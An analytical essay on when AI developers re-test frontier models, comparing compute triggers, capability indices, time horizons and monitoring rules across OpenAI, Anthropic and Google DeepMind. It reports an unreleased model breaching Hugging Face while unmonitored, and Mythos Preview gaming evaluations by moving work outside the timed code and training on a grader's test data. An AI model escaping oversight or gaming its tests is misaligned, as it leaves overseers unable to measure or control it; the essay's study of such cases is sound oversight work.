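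Reasoning models are a harder case for Google DeepMind's wording, which treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's pretrained network, they might all count as later versions of GPT-4o, and none would be sure of a full assessment. The check after post-training would very likely have caught them, because their science and mathematics scores rose so much. A gain confined to hacking might not show up on general benchmarks, though, and Google DeepMind may or may not run the light versions of its specialised tests.

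These rules are most likely to miss gains from a better scaffold for an existing model, since it involves neither a new model nor a post-training run. OpenAI's rule covers significant new features and agents that the company deploys itself, but OpenAI has to notice customer-written scaffolds by watching for new techniques. Google DeepMind tests its models with scaffolding and extra inference compute from the start and learns from monitoring after release, but a new scaffold does not by itself trigger a new assessment.

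Anthropic's schedule has an advantage here because every report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, including unchanged ones. The company therefore has to report again on a two-year-old model that somebody has since turned into a better agent with a new scaffold. But the policy does not clearly require Anthropic to rerun the tests, so it could reprint old results that don't reflect the scaffold's effect.

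### Models that stay inside the company

Automated AI research makes internal models more important, because a company can use a model to develop its successor months before releasing it. The company may also have good commercial reasons never to release its best research model. A rule that applies only at release would leave the most relevant model untested.

OpenAI's rule covers significant internal agents if they substantially extend the frontier of capability. For a model in development, the company picks a checkpoint to test if its forecasts and threat models suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecasts miss a risk, the model may not be tested during training.

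Google DeepMind requires senior approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building its own security systems, once a model has reached one of the company's thresholds for AI research or stealth. But the only full assessment with a definite date comes before the first outside release. The company says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it may use its own rate of research progress as evidence about the research thresholds. It argues, sensibly, that outsiders might work harder than Google to get weapons advice out of a model but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

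Google DeepMind requires no extra safeguards against misuse, such as seeking help with weapons, when it deploys models internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

One condition in Anthropic's rule is easier to apply. The company's Risk Reports must include any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Because this condition depends on how Anthropic uses a model, staff can usually tell whether it applies without a capability test, though "large-scale" leaves some room for argument.

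Anthropic has narrowed its coverage of internal models. The February 2026 version of its policy included internal models that posed significantly greater risks under any of its capability thresholds, including those for biological and chemical weapons. By July, only risks from misalignment and automated research counted. The narrower wording makes sense if the main concern is what a model does while working for the company, but less sense if somebody might steal the weights, because a thief could use an unreleased model to design a weapon as well as a released one.

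### Judgement under pressure in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's rule faced a hard test within eighteen months. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same weeks, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

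OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The failure was in monitoring during a test, so it does not show that OpenAI skipped a re-test it should have run. But the framework requires staff to make the same kind of decision about models in development, when they have to guess how capable a model is before deciding how carefully to examine it.

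The Astra case is more encouraging because OpenAI identified a dangerous model before release without referring to a compute multiple. After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, after more evaluations, that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, "High". OpenAI has not said what prompted the first tests, so it is unclear whether the "plausible chance" rule led to them.

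In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected at the time that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI began the rewrite only as Astra approached the Critical threshold, and announced it on August 18, 2026. In the meantime, it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

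Some of OpenAI's new measures depend less on forecasts. Constantin reports that the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token (the fragment of text it processes at each step) and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. This adds about 20 percent to the compute bill. The monitoring is continuous, so there is no interval between checks that could become too long. However, it can catch only what a model actually does, while a capability evaluation is meant to find out what the model could do if asked.

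In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would tie the check to an event the company's own systems record and would cover the kind of training that produced o1. OpenAI described its recommendations as initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

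A rule based on judgement also depends on who does the judging. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company's leaders also appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without the group, though the board can reverse those decisions.

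### Legal thresholds in raw compute

Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds while companies moved away from them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws count raw compute, without adjusting for better algorithms.

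These thresholds determine which models the law covers, not when to test them next. Raw compute has advantages for deciding coverage. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it to within a factor of two or three. A startup that trains small models can also tell at once that the law does not apply to it. An effective compute threshold would require every company to agree on a baseline, a dataset and a curve.

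The weakness of a fixed FLOP threshold is that it covers a different level of capability each year. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, a model with the abilities of today's 10^26 FLOP model will need only 10^25 FLOP in about two years. At 10x a year, that drop would take one year. Models as capable as those the law was written for would then fall below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission may still designate such models as a systemic risk case by case.

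A model can already be over the European compute threshold and under the Californian one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each used between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put both in this gap. GPT-5, the most capable of the three, is also in the gap if it used about as much compute as GPT-4o. In practice, this matters little for a company as large as OpenAI, which publishes one framework to meet both laws, but it matters more for a smaller developer with unusually efficient methods.

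OpenAI has separate frameworks for the two kinds of rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the laws define by compute, and it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on a legal compute threshold, and it covers larger harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

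California's law also addresses internal use, which the compute threshold alone would not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The EU's obligations, by contrast, apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company that built it.

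### What an outsider can check

When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it could identify and report the lapse because its policy contained a date. A standard such as "plausible chance" sets no date against which to measure a delay. If OpenAI wrongly decided that an internal agent did not substantially extend the frontier, an outsider would probably find out only after something had gone wrong, and might not know that the agent existed.

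But the old rules were less transparent than this suggests. Anthropic never published the effective compute calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the public had to trust the company's statement that the model was below 4x. Google DeepMind had described its intervals only as an aim. Outsiders could check the calendar intervals reasonably well if a company published its test dates, but they could not check the compute multiples. The multiples were mainly useful to people inside the company and any auditor it let in, who could ask for the calculation and see whether staff had followed the rule.

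Outsiders can still check compliance with several parts of the new rules. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report within six months. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release, so a missing report would be obvious. Google DeepMind makes no similar promise in its framework about the checks it runs after post-training. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but that notice would come only after the re-testing.

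Anthropic has done the most to let other people examine its reasoning, although each measure has limits. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas under the February version of its policy all staff with regular clearance received them. It discloses where it has redacted the public version. An independent trust that helps oversee the company can ask for an outside review, but the policy requires one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research. Outside reviewers also check the company's procedures every year. They can confirm the date of a report, but probably little more than that somebody considered whether a model was "significantly more capable".

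Critics also object that the new rules cover only named risks. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these must be risks OpenAI considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model could become much more capable in some other way without a "plausible chance" of reaching any listed threshold. A compute trigger would still require a test, because it doesn't depend on which ability improves. This advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because the test would mostly cover risks the company had already named.

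Anthropic has defended flexibility since 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The tests it completed behind schedule in 2024 support this, because Anthropic thought the delay improved them, and a good rule would not punish a short delay that improves the work. The two lessons Anthropic drew from its first year were that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. Compliance is harder to track under a flexible rule.

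In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to depend on those assessments alone, it kept to an earlier promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

That promise is a useful compromise, and OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol is similar. Both replace the vague word "significantly" with a comparison to a particular model. Once the newer model is released, customers can run both models on the same tasks and see whether the company's claim is plausible. They can't do this for a model that stays inside the company, and people can still disagree about what counts as "clearly".

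The consequences of a test have changed as well. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A timely test is therefore less likely than before to stop a training run, and its main effect is to inform the company, its reviewers and the public.

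California's law gives large developers a reason to avoid numbers in their own rules unless a regulator demands them. The law requires these developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised to test at every 4x increase in effective compute could break the law by missing a test or making a bad estimate. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to test when it saw a "plausible chance" of danger.

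## Other units a trigger could use

A re-testing rule can set a fixed threshold in units other than effective compute. A developer could use points on a general scale of ability, the length of the tasks its models can finish, or the speed at which they improve. It could also drop the numerical threshold and re-test after certain events, or run cheap tests continuously.

### A fixed rise in a capability index

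A capability index turns scores on many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the model behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the ability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability grows. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the study estimated them by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The calculation doesn't use training compute or release dates, so a gain in ability counts whatever its source.

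Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also estimates how uncertain each score is. This version fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a company must run a full test after every 5-point rise, and its last fully tested model stood at 145. Epoch AI gives the figures for two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The old model should score 48 percent on ARC-AGI and 49 percent on WeirdML. To estimate a new model's ability from its score p on one benchmark, the company rearranges the formula:

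C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

If the new model scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI, its ability is 145.4 + 0.94 / 0.21, or about 150, and a full test is due. The same model should score 59 percent on WeirdML, so a rule such as "test when scores rise by 20 points" would give different results on the two benchmarks.

The best models gain about 15 points a year on the index, so a rule requiring a new test after every 5-point gain would mean testing roughly every four months, or every two months if the rate of progress doubled. According to Epoch AI, when the index came out, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could finish.

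The 2025 study also allows a rough conversion into effective compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ability rose with the logarithm of training compute. On a scale where the study's gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points, a 5-point rise took about 3.5x as much compute on average, with a range of 2.9x to 5.8x across the families. The table applies this to the study's scores for some well-known models.

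| Newer model | Compared with | Rise in points | Equivalent growth in effective compute | Full test at 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 2.3x (2.0x to 3.2x) | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | 7.1 | 6.0x (4.5x to 12x) | yes |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 12.1 | 21x (13x to 70x) | yes |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 13.3 | 28x (16x to 106x) | yes |

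The index would have required testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not set off Anthropic's own compute trigger, and GPT-5, which most ways of counting compute would have missed. The compute multiples in the lower rows are uncertain because they extrapolate a trend from Llama models to much larger gains, but the trigger uses only the scores.

Anthropic already has its own version of such an index, which it introduced in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It uses the index as evidence on whether AI research has sped up, not to decide when to test. Google DeepMind comes closer to using general scores as a trigger, since it looks at them after post-training runs, but it has not published a fixed score increase that would prompt a re-test.

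A fixed step would be hard to apply to Anthropic's index today. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives that model 161.98 points, with a 95 percent interval from 158.20 to 169.00, more than twice as wide as a 5-point step. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, the two models before it, scored 159.46 and 160.73, with similar intervals. Some of the error is probably common to all three, which would make the gaps between them more certain than the intervals suggest. Even so, the company could not be confident that a measured rise of 2.5 points was really below 5.

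Much of this uncertainty comes from saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum. On ARC-AGI, with the slope above, the difference between 97 and 99 percent corresponds to more than 5 points of ability, so a couple of faulty questions could set off the trigger or hide a real gain. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. The remedy is a steady supply of harder tests, written before the models arrive.

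Companies can also train towards the benchmarks. An inflated score brings the next test forward, so the greater risk is a missed re-test on a later model. If a company tunes one model hard for the benchmarks and the next one less so, the second may be far more capable but score almost no higher.

Equal steps on the index may not mean equal increases in danger either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 155 to 160 could therefore matter much more than one from 130 to 135. The objection is fair, but it also applies to effective compute, since a dangerous ability can appear within a single doubling.

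### The jump in exploit-writing

A general index can also hide a jump in one field, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

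Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above an earlier trend on Anthropic's general index. That trend rose about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. The general score therefore also jumped, but probably by less.

Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two months earlier. If it was on the cybersecurity trend, exploit-writing advanced in those two months by about nine months of normal progress, or five at the low end of the interval. Either way, a trigger set at four months of normal progress on the cybersecurity index would have required a test.

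That calculation relies on some benchmarks that evaluators did not have at the time. Many of the tests people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked alike. The gap became clear only with newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI published its index in June, two months after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected partners. A company that relied on the older public benchmarks could have missed the jump at the time of that release.

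The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the April version was much stronger. A rule that requires only one test, partway through development, can produce an accurate result for a version the company never releases.

The index also measures little of a model's ability to find unknown flaws, as opposed to exploiting known ones. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that this ability was what really worried people, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for it. Evidence from outside the laboratory is ambiguous. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a heavily audited code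 library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up in a field where performance was already rising rapidly.

A company could set a separate trigger for each dangerous field and test whenever any of them fires. This would have caught the gain in exploit-writing. It would also produce more false alarms, because each field's index would rest on fewer benchmarks than the general index. A field without good benchmarks would have no trigger.

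### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, a more intuitive unit. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A developer could promise to run a full test each time the horizon doubles.

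The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 3x growth in effective compute, so this step would be a little smaller than Anthropic's old 4x. The horizon was doubling every four to five months in late 2025. Unlike a compute measure, it covers the whole system, including reasoning and scaffolding. It is also easy to understand, since a manager needs no statistics to see why a model that can work alone for two days should be re-tested.

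Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, an article by a security company, gives METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos as 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 3 hours at 80 percent. An evaluator would have trouble distinguishing the next doubling from chance. If success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, and the curve keeps its shape, a model with a 32-hour horizon at 50 percent should succeed on 64 percent of 16-hour tasks, a gain of 14 percentage points. With 20 tasks of that length, the standard error is about 11 points, nearly as large as the gain.

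More tasks would help, but they are expensive. If three people each attempt 20 tasks of 16 hours, the evaluator pays for 120 working days. After task length doubles three times, to 128 hours, the same exercise takes 960 working days. At the late 2025 pace, the length of tasks models can complete would grow that much in 12 to 15 months. Asking experts to estimate how long a task would take is much cheaper than timing people doing it, but the estimates add another source of error.

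The computing budget also affects the result. UK AISI caps the number of tokens a model may use when it measures time horizons in cybersecurity. Flare quotes the institute's explanation that the cap understates what models can do but lets researchers measure horizons and compare them. This is reasonable if the cap understates every model's ability by the same proportion, which seems unlikely. In the institute's simulated network attacks, GPT-4o stopped improving well before 10 million tokens, while Epoch AI used runs of 100 million tokens for later models. A fixed cap therefore understates strong models more than weak ones, which makes growth look slower than it is.

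A time horizon measured on software tasks is also weak evidence of a model's ability in laboratory biology. A 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold for safety, since under Anthropic's first policy a single success in ten tries counted as a pass.

### Anthropic's test for doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the speed of progress as one test of whether the company has reached its capability threshold for automated research. To meet this test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in its models' aggregate capabilities at double the normal rate. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

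The definition has changed because it was unclear what to compare the rate of progress with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) compared it only with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose that growth in effective compute would have slowed from 9x to 3x a year as easy gains ran out, but AI assistance kept it at 9x. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. The April wording suggests that this meets the threshold. Since July, the definition has also required progress to be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained over at least three model generations without much AI help, so the same company would be below the threshold.

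Anthropic explains that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the overall pace may not change. It adds that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The difficulty seems real because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI, and the test also requires a judgement about causes and a forecast.

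The April system card shows how much this leaves to judgment. Anthropic estimated that progress on its index had sped up by as much as 4.3x, depending on where it split the data, but concluded that the threshold had not been met. It attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers and declined to publish the details. It also noted that the measurement covers past progress, including earlier models' help in building Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns future progress. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only later.

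Staff had reported about a fourfold gain in productivity, and Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If so, progress grows with about the fifth root of productivity, and a fourfold gain speeds it up only 1.3x. Tadepalli's formula would give 2.1x for the same gain. A company and its critics could therefore accept the same survey results and still disagree about whether progress had doubled.

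In September, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a one-time rise that shifted the trend upwards without making it steeper. METR later estimated from the same index that Anthropic had been progressing about twice as fast for a year. With so few models, either reading is possible. If the original rate was 15 points a year, doubling it adds 6 extra points in about five months, the same as a single 6-point jump. After that, the gap between the two predictions grows by only 1.25 points a month, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each score.

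On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, it said that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing concerned the company's direction.

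Relying on expectations could allow a company to act months earlier than if it waited for firm measurements. Anthropic warned in September that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to detect a very recent speed-up. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, particularly when much of the evidence is confidential.

Meeting the threshold does not make Anthropic's Risk Reports more frequent.

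### A clock that runs on measured progress

A company could fairly easily tie its testing interval to the pace of progress. If it tests every six months at normal speed, it could divide six months by its measured speed-up. It would not need to know whether people or AI systems produced the extra progress, because the original interval would be too long either way.

The date of the next test would depend heavily on the estimate. With METR's central figure for Anthropic, 1.9x, the test would be due after 3.2 months. Bot Mutiny reports a 95 percent interval around that figure, and the test would be due after 4.0 months at the lower end (1.5x) and 2.1 months at the upper end (2.8x). With the figure that includes all developers' models, 1.4x, it would be due after 4.3 months. A careful rule would use the upper end of the interval, since a late test is worse than an unnecessary one.

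Speed also takes time to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated sudden accelerations, and its method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when the data had moderate noise and all models sped up. It detected larger accelerations hardly any sooner. At eight times the normal pace, models would gain 20 points in two months, or four steps of a 5-point rule, before the clock sped up.

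The method also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration, and the study recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real data, the method found a 1.95x speed-up from about April 2024, just below the study's chosen cut-off of 2x. A rule that shortened the re-testing interval only after a confirmed doubling would therefore have left it unchanged.

A trigger based on the level of the index avoids some of this delay. If the pace of progress doubles the day after a test, a 5-point rise takes two months instead of four, and the rule requires a test as soon as a new model shows that rise. The company needs only one good measurement of the latest model, whereas measuring a change in the rate takes several models from before and after it. A measured rate seems more useful for planning, such as hiring enough testers, and for shortening a calendar deadline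 that serves as a backstop.

### Testing after a change of method

A developer can also tie tests to engineering changes, such as starting a new kind of reinforcement learning, giving a model new tools, adopting a different agent scaffold or replacing the model that staff use. The company's records would show when each change happened, and nobody would need to convert it into compute. If a new method brings a sudden 5x gain, this trigger works better than any fixed step, because the test comes before further growth adds to the gain.

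The amount of testing depends on how many changes count as triggers. A company that makes two such changes a month and gives each a month-long test will always have two rounds in progress. It therefore has to limit the rule to major changes, which leaves small ones untested. Ten improvements of 15 percent each multiply to about 4x, although none would seem worth a test. Automated research makes this kind of buildup more likely, since agents can try many small improvements at once.

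One remedy is for engineers to estimate the gain from each change, multiply the estimates, and start a full test when the product reaches a set limit. Techniques often overlap, so this running tally would usually overstate the total gain and trigger the test early. It would understate the gain when a technique helps a new model more than the model engineers measured it on.

The records would not include scaffolds written outside the company, so it would still need to test its older models with new public tools from time to time.

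### Cheap tests on every checkpoint

Running automated tests on every checkpoint, and full tests only after a warning, would shorten the first interval to days. It would also help with cases like Mythos Preview, where an unusual checkpoint followed an ordinary one.

The computing cost is modest. At $50,000 a round, the most that Anthropic's 2023 budget implied, weekly tests would cost $2.6 million a year. False alarms may cost more, because each one could start a month of full testing. If a harmless checkpoint has a 5 percent chance of setting off the alarm, weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year. Requiring two warnings in a row would remove most of them but delay the response to a real warning by a week.

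People still have to check the results, because models cheat. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to speed up the training of a language model, it moved the work to a part of the program that was not timed. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that failed its checks and had people review every top-scoring run.

A bigger problem is that the warning can stay on permanently. On the language-model task, a 4x speed-up counted as four to eight hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview averaged 52x. By September, recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had already relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge Claude Opus 4.6,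 because most of its autonomy tests had saturated.

Anthropic's CoBench is harder to exhaust. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. The company's daily work keeps producing new problems, so the test can grow with little extra effort. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. But Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, possibly because it ran shorter investigations. A trigger that required a higher score than the last model's would not have prompted a re-test of Mythos 5.1.

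Automated tests are weaker still in biology, where Anthropic calls them necessary but not sufficient and also relies on experts and non-experts working with the model. That work revealed some of the weaknesses that mattered most to Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas.

A middle tier of testing could reduce the number of full rounds. METR made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities with ten business days of access, a few tests of its own and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. The model did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where feedback is constant. It remained below expert level in open-ended research and in evaluating arguments, which needed the most judgement. Automated tests that take little effort to run mostly cover tasks with constant feedback, so a developer that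 waits for a warning from them will be measuring the skills in which models are already strongest.
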